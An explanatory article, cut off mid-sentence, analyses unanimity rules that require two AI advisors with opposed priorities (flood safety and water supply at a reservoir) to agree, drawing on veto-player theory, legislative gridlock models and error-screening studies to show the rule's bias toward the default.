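# Requiring two opposed AI advisors to agree: the unanimity rule and its bias toward inaction

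## What does it mean for an action to need the consent of two opposed advisors?

A unanimity rule lets a group take an action only if every voting member approves. Many criminal juries convict on those terms, and many business partnerships need every partner's signature before they take on debt. Engineers have begun to apply the rule to AI systems. Several models judge a proposed action, each by a different standard, and the system acts only if none of them objects. The smallest version uses two models with opposed priorities. This stops either priority from overriding the other, but it also lets either model block any action, so the usual worry is that good actions will be blocked.

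An advisor here is an AI model that judges proposed actions by a priority its designers gave it. Two advisors have opposed priorities if their goals rank at least some outcomes in opposite order, so more information would not end their disagreement. An advisor "prefers" one outcome to another if it scores that outcome higher, whether or not the model has wants of its own.

### How the rule works

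An action is proposed, usually by a human operator but possibly by another model, and each advisor approves or blocks it. The action goes ahead only if both approve, and otherwise the default stays in place.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) states the unanimity rule for six language-model modules at the AI lab of the bank Santander. Each module assessed technical proposals by its own rubric, and the system accepted a proposal only if every module recommended "accept". For two advisors, if approval is 1 and a block is 0, the decision is a₁ × a₂, which equals 1 only when both approve. The formula does not account for how strongly an advisor objects, so an advisor that scores a proposal slightly below the default blocks it just as completely as one that scores it as a disaster.

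Each advisor is what political scientists call a veto player, which George Tsebelis defined in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. The proposer has a different kind of power, because the advisors can approve only what someone proposes.

### A reservoir with two advisors

Suppose the operator of a dam may change the reservoir's target water level only if two AI models approve. One model's priority is flood safety, and its ideal level is 40% full. The other's is water supply, and its ideal is 80%. Each model gives a level a higher score the closer it is to that model's ideal.

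Say the target now stands at 60% and the operator proposes 50%. That takes the flood advisor from 20 points off its ideal to 10, so it approves. It takes the supply advisor from 20 points off to 30, so it blocks, and the target stays at 60%. A proposal of 70% fails in the same way with the roles exchanged. (Whether any change can pass depends on where the target starts.)

This conflict is standard in water management. The National Institute of Hydrology's *Introduction to Reservoir Operation*, written for Indian conditions, explains that conservation works best when the reservoir is as full as possible at the end of the monsoon filling period, while flood control needs empty space to absorb the next flood. AI systems that manage reservoirs face the same conflict. *MARLIN* (2025), a design for managing networks of reservoirs with learning agents, balances safety, supply, ecology and efficiency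 as joint objectives, and says the conflict between flood safety and supply is worst during extreme events.

Lake Mendocino in northern California is a fairly close human counterpart. The US Army Corps of Engineers operates the dam for flood control, and Sonoma Water, the local agency, decides how much water to release when the level is in the supply pool. The two agencies divide the reservoir by depth, so they don't have a mutual veto. But the same two priorities, flood control and water supply, compete for space in the lake, and its recent history shows what kind of disagreement they have.

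### Different goals and different beliefs

The flood advisor and the supply advisor could disagree about a proposal for two reasons. They might differ on the chance of a major storm this week, with one putting it at 30% and the other at 5%. Or they might both put it at 10% but score the result differently.

In the 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, which concerns how things are, from disagreement in attitude, which concerns what to favour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. One of his examples is a mother who does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous. The son agrees about the danger but wants to play anyway. Real disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. A union and a company arguing over wages may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, but even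 if they settled every such fact, their aims could still differ, which would keep the dispute open.

Shared evidence can settle a disagreement of belief, but it is not guaranteed to. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two agents who start with different probabilities and watch the same stream of data indefinitely will converge in their forecasts, provided that they agree at the outset about which events have probability zero (the theorem is set out in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*). Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that a finite amount of shared evidence need not bring two ideally rational agents to agree, and that without the condition about probability zero, their opinions can move apart even with an endless stream.

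For goals there is no such theorem, and a small model shows why. Oraiopoulos and Kavadias, in *Is Diversity (Un)Biased?*, study executive committees that approve or reject risky projects. A good project earns V and costs c. A bad one earns nothing and still costs c. Each member i also counts a private opportunity cost tᵢ, the value of whatever else the resources could have done. If a member believes that the project is good with probability p, approval is worth

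p(V − c − tᵢ) + (1 − p)(−c − tᵢ) = pV − c − tᵢ

and rejection is worth zero. A member judging alone therefore approves when p is greater than (c + tᵢ)/V.

If V = 10 and c = 2, a member with t = 1 approves when p is above 0.3, and a member with t = 5 approves when p is above 0.7. If both believe that p is 0.5, they split even though they agree on the facts. New evidence might still lead them to agree, because both would approve if it raised p to 0.9, even though their goals would be as different as before. But if the second member has t = 9, the threshold is 1.1, which no probability can reach. That member would reject the project even if it were certain to be good by the first member's standards. This is the case of opposed priorities in the strict sense, where evidence about p cannot change the second member's vote.

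A surprisingly large part of a real conflict can be about facts. Lake Mendocino's old operating manual required the Corps to release water after a storm to make room for the next one. It did so in December 2012, and the lake's level fell by more than 35%, according to NOAA's *Improving Reliability for Droughts and Floods*. The following year was the driest on record, and the lake stayed very low through 2014. The managers had lacked a good forecast. Under the newer practice, they may keep storm water if forecasters predict no major rain for several days and the operators could still get the water safely past the flood-prone areas downstream before the next storm. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports a 19% gain in storage in water year 2020, the third driest in 127 years. In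 October 2025 the partners signed a revised manual that lets the Corps hold up to 11,650 additional acre-feet in the flood space when forecasts indicate that this is safe (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a page from CW3E, the weather research centre that helped to develop the practice, reports that it had added some 54,500 acre-feet at Lake Mendocino by March 2026.

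Neither agency had to give up its mission for this, because better forecasts removed the cases where their missions only seemed to conflict. Forecasts help less in a week when everyone accepts a 10% chance of a dangerous storm and must decide whether to hold the water. The running example includes only this harder kind of disagreement, so the two advisors' ideals remain 40% and 80% after both have seen all the same forecasts.

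An operator who sees only "block" cannot tell which kind of disagreement caused it. *Coordination Technology for Active Support Networks* (2017) recommends argument when the parties differ much in belief, negotiation when they differ much in preference, and deliberation when they differ much in both. It warns that the parties often cannot tell which kind of conflict they have, and that they can have an incentive to misrepresent it. Asking each model for its storm forecast separately from its verdict would at least show the factual part of the disagreement.

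### Status quo, default and inaction

The status quo is the policy or state of affairs in force before the decision, here the 60% target. The default is whatever follows if the advisors do not agree. Designers usually make the two the same, but they need not, so the common claim that "nothing happens" without agreement is imprecise. Suppose the target expires every October and the reservoir reverts to 45% under its licence unless both advisors approve a renewal. The flood advisor can then bring the level 15 points closer to its own ideal by blocking the renewal.

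The rule's "bias toward inaction" is strictly a bias toward the default, which need not be neutral or mean leaving the gates alone. Holding a 60% target through a wet winter means opening the gates repeatedly. At Lake Mendocino in 2012, the default was a large release of water, and managers who wanted to keep the gates shut would have needed permission to deviate from the manual.

Calling a rule biased requires a standard for good and bad actions that does not come from either advisor. For the reservoir, that standard can be the operator's overall balance of flood damage against water shortage. An omission error is rejecting an action that would have been good, and a commission error is taking one that turns out bad. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) uses these two errors to describe how committees screen projects. With opposed advisors, an omission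 error can occur without anyone making a mistake. The flood advisor may forecast perfectly, apply its priority as its designers intended, and still block a change that would improve the operator's overall balance.

The bias toward inaction is the rule's tendency to reject good actions more often than it would if action and inaction needed equal support. Under unanimity, an action needs both advisors' approval, while one advisor's objection is enough to keep the default. In Csaszar's simplest example, two reviewers each independently approve half of 100 projects. About 25 projects pass if both reviewers must approve, and about 75 pass if one approval is enough. If a coin toss settled each disagreement, about 50 would pass.

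### Why majority voting is no way out

With two advisors, majority voting is the same as requiring unanimity. A strict majority means more than half the votes, so both advisors must agree. The two rules differ only when there is a third advisor, because two votes out of three are then enough.

With two advisors, the wording of the threshold determines whether one or both must agree. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), which compares ways for groups of language models to settle on an answer, defines a majority as 50% of the agents, a supermajority as 66% and unanimity as all of them. Applied literally to two agents, the 50% threshold requires only one to agree, and the 66% threshold requires both.

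Two advisors can cast only four combinations of votes. Any sensible rule allows an action when both approve and rejects it when both block, so the choice of rule matters only when they split. Under unanimity, every split results in the default, and there are only a few other ways to handle one.

The operator could let either advisor authorise an action. A proposal would then go ahead whenever the advisors disagreed about it, which is unstable when their priorities are opposed. The flood advisor could authorise a move from 60% to 50%, the supply advisor could then authorise a move from 50% to 70%, and nothing in the rule would stop them from overriding each other indefinitely.

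Weighing the advisors' scores is more promising. As a comparison with unanimity, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz had each module score a proposal between 0 and 1 and accepted it if the average reached 0.6. If the flood advisor scored a proposal at 0.9 and the supply advisor scored it at 0.4, the average would be 0.65 and the proposal would pass. The average reflects how strongly each advisor favors or opposes a proposal, but a high score from one can outweigh an objection from the other. Somebody also has to decide how to compare scores from different models.

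Or a third party could decide. In one of the procedures in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a new neutral agent reads all the final answers and writes its own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a version with people in it: a human and an AI judge a case independently, and a second human breaks ties. If each human is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, the arrangement is right with probability

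0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.83

which is better than any of them alone. The calculation assumes that each case has a correct answer, though. For a disagreement of belief that is reasonable. Where the advisors' goals differ, the tie-breaker has no hidden fact to find and ends up supplying a third set of priorities.

### The case for the rule, and the worry

A mutual veto is attractive mainly because nobody can trade away either priority without its advisor's approval. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this with a language model playing three representatives. Each was told to get the most for its own group, and each group had a stated fallback payoff if the vote failed. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left some group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity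 passed two, and both benefited everyone. In a later set of games under unanimity, the representative who stood to lose voted down all 83 harmful offers, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed, so the vetoes were selective. However, the voters could see exactly what their own group would get from each offer, while a flood model's forecast of next month's rain is much less certain. The rule also partly protects against a faulty model. If a broken gauge leads the flood advisor to approve everything, the supply advisor can still block, at least where the bad action also harms supply. The rule doesn't protect against a faulty advisor that blocks everything, which would keep the target where it is.

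Alexander Hamilton raised the same worry in December 1787, when he attacked the rule that important decisions of the American Congress needed nine of the thirteen states. In *The Federalist 22*, he wrote that people feel safe under such rules because nothing improper is likely to pass, but "we forget how much good may be prevented", and a government that cannot assemble the votes is often "kept in a state of inaction". In the Santander experiment, the unanimity rule rejected all six proposals, while averaging the scores accepted all six. The proposals were designs for keeping a computer network in agreement when some of its machines misbehave, and all had already met every hard requirement. That was a single run with six vetoes, where the reservoir has two, and meeting the requirements does not prove that a design was worth adopting, so nobody can say how many of the rejections were omission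 errors. Ali's games give clearer evidence, because every conflict game included one plan that would have left all three groups better off. Under unanimity, that plan passed in only 2 of 24 attempts; in the other 22, the proposer never put it to the vote.

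## Which changes can two opposed veto holders both accept?

When the reservoir's target was 60%, the two advisors rejected both 50% and 70%, and would have rejected every other level. If the target were 90%, the same advisors with the same ideals would approve a wide range of changes. Veto-player theory, which George Tsebelis developed in the 1990s to compare how easily political systems change their policies, explains the difference.

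The theory assumes, as the reservoir example does, that each veto player has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If it is empty, nothing can pass. *Decision Making in Political Systems* uses the size of the winset to measure policy stability, meaning how hard the status quo is to change. A large winset contains more proposals that could replace the status quo, so it is more likely to include one that also satisfies an outside constraint, such as a budget. A small winset allows only small changes, which may not be worth making if changing policy is itself a burden.

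### One water level

Take an advisor whose ideal is x, and a target that now stands at q. The advisor approves any level between q and 2x − q, which is the point equally far from the ideal on the other side. (Assume that it blocks a tie.) With ideals of 40 for flood safety and 80 for water supply, and levels that can't go below 0 or above 100, this gives:

| Target now | Flood advisor approves | Supply advisor approves | Both approve |
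|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 60 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 to 100 | nothing |
| 75 | 5 to 75 | 75 to 85 | nothing |
| 90 | 0 to 90 | 70 to 90 | 70 to 90 |
| 100 | 0 to 100 | 60 to 100 | 60 to 100 |

The advisors cannot agree to change any target from 40 to 80, because raising it moves the level further from the flood advisor's ideal and lowering it moves the level further from the supply advisor's. This interval is the unanimity core, the set of policies that unanimous consent cannot change once they are in force. Tsebelis credits the first coherent analysis of the subject to Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller, who calculated such cores for the American constitution in 1987.

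The core includes policies that heavily favor one advisor. A target of 79 is one point from the supply advisor's ideal and 39 from the flood advisor's, yet it is exactly as hard to change as a target of 60. A mutual veto therefore preserves whatever level in the core was in force when the advisors received their vetoes, rather than moving it toward a fair compromise.

Outside the core, the range of levels both advisors would accept grows with the target's distance from the nearer ideal. From 82 they could agree only on levels between 78 and 82, while from 100 they could agree on any level between 60 and 100. One change can also prevent later ones. If the operator moves the target from 90 to 75, the new target is inside the core, where the advisors can't agree on any further change.

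When the default differs from the status quo, the advisors compare a proposal with the default. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo". If a target of 60 is expiring and the level would revert to 45 without renewal, the flood advisor would block renewal. If the level would revert to 10, both advisors would approve renewal, because both consider 10 worse than 60.

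### Distance between the advisors, and a third advisor between them

Moving the advisors' ideals apart makes policy more stable. If the supply advisor's ideal were 60 instead of 80, the core would run from 40 to 60, and from a target of 90 the two could agree on anything between 30 and 90. With the ideal at 80, they can agree only on targets between 70 and 90, and with the ideal at 90 or above, they could not agree on any change. If the starting target were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, it would be stuck 40% of the time with ideals of 40 and 80, and 60% of the time with ideals of 30 and 90.

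Tsebelis (2002) explains in *Veto Players* that having many veto players with distant ideals is enough to produce stability, but having few does not guarantee change. Even a single advisor with complete control would leave the target alone if it already matched that advisor's ideal.

Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because a proposal must still satisfy all the earlier players as well as the new one. But it may not shrink the winset either. Suppose the operator adds an ecology advisor with an ideal of 60. If the current target is 90, this advisor approves anything between 30 and 90, which includes the whole range from 70 to 90 that the first two approve. If the target is 20, it approves anything between 20 and 100, which again rules out nothing the first two approve. If the target is between 40 and 80, the first two already block every change. The third veto therefore has no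 effect, provided that all three advisors judge by distance and make no errors.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this the absorption rule and proves it for any number of issues. A dividing line halfway between a proposal and the status quo separates the points closer to the proposal from those closer to the status quo. If the two outer advisors prefer the proposal, both their ideals lie on its side of the line. Any ideal between them must lie there too, so the middle advisor also prefers the proposal.

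Because of this rule, counting vetoes can be misleading. A French president's power to refuse the government's ordinances makes little difference when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he used this power to block the ordinances, and the majority had to pass the measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In the reservoir, an ecology advisor with an ideal of 95 would stretch the core to 40–95, so a target of 90 could no longer change.

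### What the right to propose is worth

If the winset is empty, it makes no difference who proposes. Otherwise the proposer can pick the point in the winset that suits it best. If the current target is 90, the flood advisor would propose a level just above 70, the lowest that the supply advisor would approve. The supply advisor would propose 80, its ideal, and the flood advisor would approve because 80 is better for flood safety than 90. The choice of proposer therefore changes the water level by about 10 points. The difference is 20 points if the current target is 100, and only two if it is 82. Tsebelis concludes that control of the agenda generally matters less as policy becomes more stable.

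These figures assume a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Without a known order of moves, the theory predicts only that the outcome will lie somewhere in the winset (*Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, 2013, chapter *Veto Players*). In the reservoir example the operator usually proposes, which gives it a good deal of influence. An operator who wants 75 can move the target there from 90 in one step, but one who wants 65 has to settle for just above 70.

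Tsebelis traces the difference between proposing and vetoing back to Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes of the common people could block decisions but had no share in executive power. American presidents face a milder version of this limit, because Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. Tsebelis therefore argues that Congress has the upper hand in legislation, despite the term "presidential system".

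### Two issues at once

So far the advisors have judged one number. Suppose they also judge when the spring refill begins. The flood advisor's ideal is a 40% target and a refill starting 60 days after 1 February. The supply advisor's ideal is an 80% target and a refill starting 30 days after 1 February. Each advisor treats one day as equal to one percentage point, so by Pythagoras's theorem their ideals are √(40² + 30²) = 50 units apart.

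Now suppose the current policy is a 69% target and a refill on day 57. If the operator raises the two issues separately, nothing can change. The target lies between the advisors' ideals of 40% and 80%, and the date lies between their ideals of day 30 and day 60, so any change to just one of them moves it further from one advisor's ideal, and that advisor blocks it. But a single proposal for a 60% target and a refill on day 45 would pass, because it reduces each advisor's distance from its ideal from about 29 units to 25. The flood advisor accepts an earlier refill to get a lower target, while the supply advisor accepts the lower target to get the earlier refill.

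The policies that both advisors prefer to the current one form a lens where two circles overlap. Each circle is centred on one advisor's ideal policy and passes through the current policy. In this example the lens is 30 units long and about 8 wide, and it covers roughly 6% of the area that the flood advisor alone would approve. If the current policy were a 63% target with a refill on day 49, the lens would be 10 units long and 1 wide, and it would cover about 0.3% of that area.

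With two issues, the lens of policies that both advisors prefer to the current one disappears only when the current policy lies on the straight line between their ideals. That line is the core. The core took up 40% of all possible targets when there was one issue, but with two it has no area, so a policy chosen without regard to the advisors' ideals would almost never fall on it. The theory therefore predicts limited change more often than no change.

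In practice, some of those limited changes won't happen. If each advisor required an improvement of at least one unit, the policy of 63% and day 49 could not change, because no proposal could improve both advisors' positions by more than about half a unit. The core would then be a band around the line. If the operator's procedure allowed only one issue per proposal, the single-issue result would apply again, and neither number could change.

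A panel of models voting by majority could also serve as one of the advisors. When several issues are at stake, a panel can be more flexible than a single model because different majorities can form within it. *Decision Making in Political Systems* shows that this flexibility is limited. If the status quo is a distance d from the panel's centre, everything the panel might accept lies within d + 2r of that centre, where r is the radius of the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the panel evenly. This radius is usually small. With a panel as one advisor, some minor changes may therefore pass even when two single advisors would have blocked any change. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes to health policy later became possible.

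### Krehbiel's gridlock interval

A similar zone of frozen policies appears in any legislature that requires more than a simple majority, even if it doesn't require unanimity. Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, analyzed the United States and concluded that supermajority procedures predictably produce gridlock, whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, and that the vote completing a simple majority matters less.

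*Revolving Gridlock*, which applies the same model, explains it by lining up the 100 senators from the most liberal to the most conservative. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill. A move to the right fails if the 41st senator from the left opposes it, and a move to the left fails if the 60th does. Policies between those two senators' ideals stay where they are. The president's veto widens the interval, because an override takes two thirds of the votes. Under a conservative president it runs from the 41st senator to the 67th, and under a liberal one from the 34th to the 60th. (A president closer to the centre than the override senator extends it less.)

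If changing a policy takes k votes out of 100, the frozen interval runs from the (101 − k)th member to the kth. It runs from the 41st to the 60th when 60 votes are needed, from the 34th to the 67th when 67 are needed, and from the first to the hundredth under unanimity. The reservoir's core runs from one advisor's ideal to the other's because it is the unanimity case for a group of two.

The order of moves matters here as well. In the version Magazinnik teaches in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the median legislator proposes a bill, the senator who is pivotal for a filibuster decides whether it goes forward, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress may override the veto. The further the old policy lies outside the interval, the further the new one can move, just as a target of 100 gives the two advisors more room than a target of 82.

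The minimum wage shows how a policy can leave the interval without anyone voting to change it. In 1977, Congress passed a law that raised the wage in steps from $2.30 an hour to $3.35, where it stayed for most of the 1980s. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against a further increase, seven short of the 60 needed. The filibuster kept the wage at $3.35, but inflation kept reducing what that could buy. According to *Revolving Gridlock*, by 1989 the wage had fallen so far below what most of Congress wanted that the deadlock ended, under a Republican president.

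### Do the assumptions hold?

Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, accepts as plain common sense that anyone with a veto will use it against policies that harm their interests, and that several veto players who want very different things will find it hard to agree. Ganghof objects to what Tsebelis adds to this argument to get exact predictions.

Fixed preferences are the first of these additions. After the United States cut taxes on companies and high earners in 1986, the Labor governments of Australia and New Zealand made cuts about as large as those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government in Britain. Tsebelis inferred from this that governments adapt easily to shocks when they have one veto player, or several with similar preferences. Ganghof replies that this doesn't explain the main fact, that left-wing parties wanted such cuts at all. Their finance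 ministers must have changed their beliefs about what high tax rates would do. If beliefs could converge across countries, they could also converge among the veto players within one country, and then the number of vetoes would hardly matter.

The reservoir advisors' ideals also depend on beliefs. The flood advisor's ideal of 40% comes from combining a priority, flood safety, with a forecast. If both advisors learned that the coming season would be dry, that ideal might rise to 65%. The core would shrink to 65–80%, leaving the target of 60% outside it, so the two could agree on any level between 60% and 70%. The operator must therefore recalculate the core whenever the forecast changes.

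Ganghof also doubts that a veto player will accept every gain, however small. An opposition party may lose votes by helping the government succeed, so it may demand a large improvement before it agrees. Ganghof measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal at which a player will accept a new policy, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. Tsebelis in effect sets the ratio at 1. Suppose it is 0.6 for both advisors and the current target is 90. The supply advisor, 10 points from its ideal, accepts only levels between 74 and 86. The flood advisor, 50 points from its ideal, accepts nothing above 70. They can't agree on any change, although under the basic theory everything between 70 and 90 should pass.

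An AI advisor has no voters to worry about, but a designer who tells it to approve only "clear improvements" lowers its ratio, perhaps without realising it. If only one advisor is this demanding, it gains bargaining power. For example, if only the supply advisor had a ratio of 0.6, the flood advisor could propose nothing lower than 74 and would lose about four points. An advisor with a ratio above 1 would approve changes for the worse, as Ganghof suggests small coalition parties sometimes do to stay in government.

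The prediction of deadlock on a single issue holds as long as each advisor's score falls steadily on both sides of its ideal, even if the advisors don't judge by distance alone. Suppose the supply advisor counts a point of shortage as twice as bad as a point of excess. From 90 it would then go no lower than 75, instead of 70. The core would still run from 40 to 80, because within it the two advisors would still want to move in opposite directions. The exact size of the winset does depend on how fast each score falls. With two issues, unequal weights can also bend the line that forms the core.

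The predictions about proposals also assume that the proposer knows what the others will accept. Tsebelis gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, who misjudged the French public and lost a referendum in 1969. If the current target were 90 and the flood advisor mistakenly believed that the supply advisor's ideal was 75, it would propose about 61. The supply advisor would block the proposal, and the target would stay at 90 even though both advisors wanted it lower.

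Side payments would be a bigger problem for this analysis, because a proposal outside the winset can pass if a veto player accepts a loss today in exchange for a later favour. Tsebelis explicitly excludes such bargains because they would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. This is a serious restriction for political parties, which trade favours constantly. It suits two models better if they vote on one proposal at a time, keep no memory of earlier votes and have nothing to offer each other. Trades within a single proposal, like the one between the target and the refill date, are still allowed.

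Researchers must also decide who the veto players are. Giuliano Bonoli found that a powerful British government had made concessions over its pension reform, and explained them by treating parts of that government as separate players. Ganghof objects that this much freedom lets a researcher construct a veto explanation for almost anything. In an AI system, the vetoes are usually written into the code, which removes most of that freedom, but the operator is easy to overlook as a veto player. An operator who wants the target at 95 will never propose lowering it from 90, so it will stay at 90 even though the advisors would approve anything between 70 and 90.

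Ganghof's most general doubt is whether anyone could prove the theory wrong. Researchers can't observe a party's preferences directly, so when a prediction fails they can blame the measurements. Tests of Krehbiel's model have had a similar difficulty. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) reports that the model's main prediction had little support until the researchers separated laws that involve ideology from laws that don't. Ganghof concludes that Tsebelis has built more a coherent framework than a testable theory.

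That conclusion is too pessimistic for two AI advisors, because the operator can test how they vote before the vetoes take effect. The operator can set a hypothetical target, ask each model to vote on every level from 0 to 100, and repeat this from other targets. If the flood advisor approves a move from 60 to 70 under the same forecast, then either its ideal is not 40 or it does not judge levels by their distance from its ideal.

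## How many good actions are lost when both advisors make mistakes?

Real models make mistakes, whereas veto-player theory assumes that an advisor can always tell which of two policies is better by its own priority. A flood model, for example, sometimes blocks a harmless change and sometimes approves a dangerous one. Adding a second advisor with a veto stops some of the dangerous changes, but it also means that either advisor can wrongly block a good change.

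Sah and Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984) to compare centralised and decentralised economies. In their model, two fallible screeners judge each project. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve, which is the unanimity rule. In a polyarchy, either screener can approve it alone, much as a second firm may take up an idea that the first turned down.

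The model leaves out conflicting objectives. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, state that the members of an organisation have the same objectives and differ only in their judgements. This describes two flood models working from different data better than it describes a flood model and a supply model. Opposed priorities change the calculation, but the simpler case shows the effect of mistakes alone.

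### Two fallible advisors with one goal

If each advisor passes an action with probability p and their mistakes are independent, both pass it with probability p². At least one passes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). Suppose each advisor passes 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones:

| Rule | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% |
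| One advisor decides alone | 80% | 20% |
| Either may approve | 96% | 36% |

Moving from one advisor to two lowers the pass rate from p to p², a drop of p(1 − p). Let g be the chance that an advisor passes a good action and b the chance that it passes a bad one. If a share s of all proposals are good, each good action is worth V and each bad one costs C, then unanimity does better than a single advisor when

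g(1 − g) × s × V < b(1 − b) × (1 − s) × C

The left side is the value of the good actions that the second veto blocks, and the right side is the harm from the bad actions that it stops. Sah and Stiglitz derive the same condition, with both sides doubled, for choosing between a hierarchy and a polyarchy. A single advisor's expected value is always exactly halfway between those of the hierarchy and the polyarchy, so a single advisor is never better than both if evaluation uses no resources.

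If each advisor passes 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, g(1 − g) and b(1 − b) are both 0.16, so the second veto blocks an extra 16% of each. If half of 100 proposals are good, it blocks 8 more good actions and 8 more bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad action does more harm than a good one does good. If 80 are good, it blocks about 13 more good actions and 3 more bad ones, so a bad action must do more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. That could easily be true of decisions about a reservoir above a town.

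The effect of a second veto also depends on how strict the advisors are. Suppose two strict advisors each pass 50% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. The second veto then blocks an additional 25 percentage points of good actions and only 9 points of bad ones. If two lenient advisors each pass 90% of good actions and 50% of bad ones, the second veto blocks an additional 9 points of good actions and 25 points of bad ones. A second veto is therefore most useful when each advisor approves too much, and least useful to an operator whose models are already cautious.

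Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring a polyarchy were more plausible than those favouring a hierarchy. They argued that bad ideas usually outnumber good ones, so sensible screeners are strict, and strict screeners do better without a double veto. They reached the same conclusion when screeners choose their own standards, even though screeners choose looser standards in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy.

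### More vetoes, and the unilateralist's curse

If n independent advisors each approve an action with probability p, they all approve it with probability pⁿ. Five advisors with the same pass rates as before would unanimously approve 33% of good actions and 0.03% of bad ones. If four approvals were enough, 74% of good actions and 0.7% of bad ones would pass. Requiring the fifth approval therefore blocks a further 41% of all good actions and less than 1% of all bad ones.

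Sah and Stiglitz give the general condition. Requiring all n approvals is the best threshold only if

(1 − s)C / sV ≥ (1 − g)/(1 − b) × (g/b)ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is how heavily the bad proposals weigh against the good ones. For pass rates of 80% and 20%, it must be at least 1 with two advisors, 4 with three, and 64 with five, so unanimity is much easier to justify with two advisors than with a large panel. In the Santander experiment, six modules rejected all six proposals. If every proposal had been good and each module had independently passed 80% of good proposals, the unanimity rule would still have rejected all six about 16% of the time.

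Letting anyone act alone creates the opposite problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers groups in which every member wants the common good and any one of them can take an action that affects all. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them overestimates the benefits enough to go ahead. For example, in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

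In the model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, a lone agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 29% with two agents and 58% with five.

If every advisor has a veto instead, the same numbers apply to good actions. When the true value is +1, at least one of two advisors blocks the action 29% of the time, and at least one of five blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed, and illustrate it with a Norse myth. The goddess Hel promised to release Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess did not, so he had to stay.

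Two advisors with these errors would block an action worth +0.5 about 52% of the time, but one worth +2 less than 5% of the time. Most of the good actions lost would therefore be only slightly worth taking, so counting them would overstate the value lost.

### A test on mutual funds

Csaszar tested the screening model on 609 mutual funds, which made 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. He sorted the funds by how they made decisions, using descriptions from the research firm Morningstar. There were 324 funds with a single manager, 233 with several managers who decided by consensus, and 52 with several managers who each bought stocks independently.

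A fund made a commission error when it bought a stock that then did worse than the average of the stocks it could have bought. It made an omission error when it passed over a stock that then did better than that average. To compare funds of different sizes, Csaszar measured each against 100,000 random portfolios with the same number of stocks, drawn from the stocks the fund had recently held.

The differences were in the direction the model predicts. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, while consensus funds bought 16. On the scale set by the random portfolios, the independent managers' omission errors were lower by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, and their commission errors were higher by 0.15 to 0.18. Csaszar estimates that reducing either error by 0.15 standard deviations would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. But one error rose about as much as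 the other fell, so the total was practically the same for all three kinds of fund.

This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect but much weaker evidence for its cause. Decision structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either error. Funds with one manager fell between the other two groups, as expected, but their difference from the consensus funds was not statistically significant. Where Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed consensus. Funds also rarely changed their structure, so the study compares different funds rather than the same fund under two rules.

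A preference for volatile stocks could also explain the difference in errors, since a volatile portfolio includes more of the big winners and more of the big losers. Csaszar controlled for each fund's sensitivity to the overall market, but not for the volatility of the individual stocks it chose. Buying more stocks could not by itself have produced the difference, because the random portfolios matched each fund's size.

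The managers in each fund also all wanted a high return. The study therefore tests what happens when fallible people with the same goal must agree. It does not measure how much more they would block if their goals conflicted.

### When the advisors make the same mistakes

Two models that read the same faulty gauge, or learned from the same data, will often go wrong together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, add such shared errors to the screening model. Let r be the correlation between the two votes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The chance that both advisors approve is then

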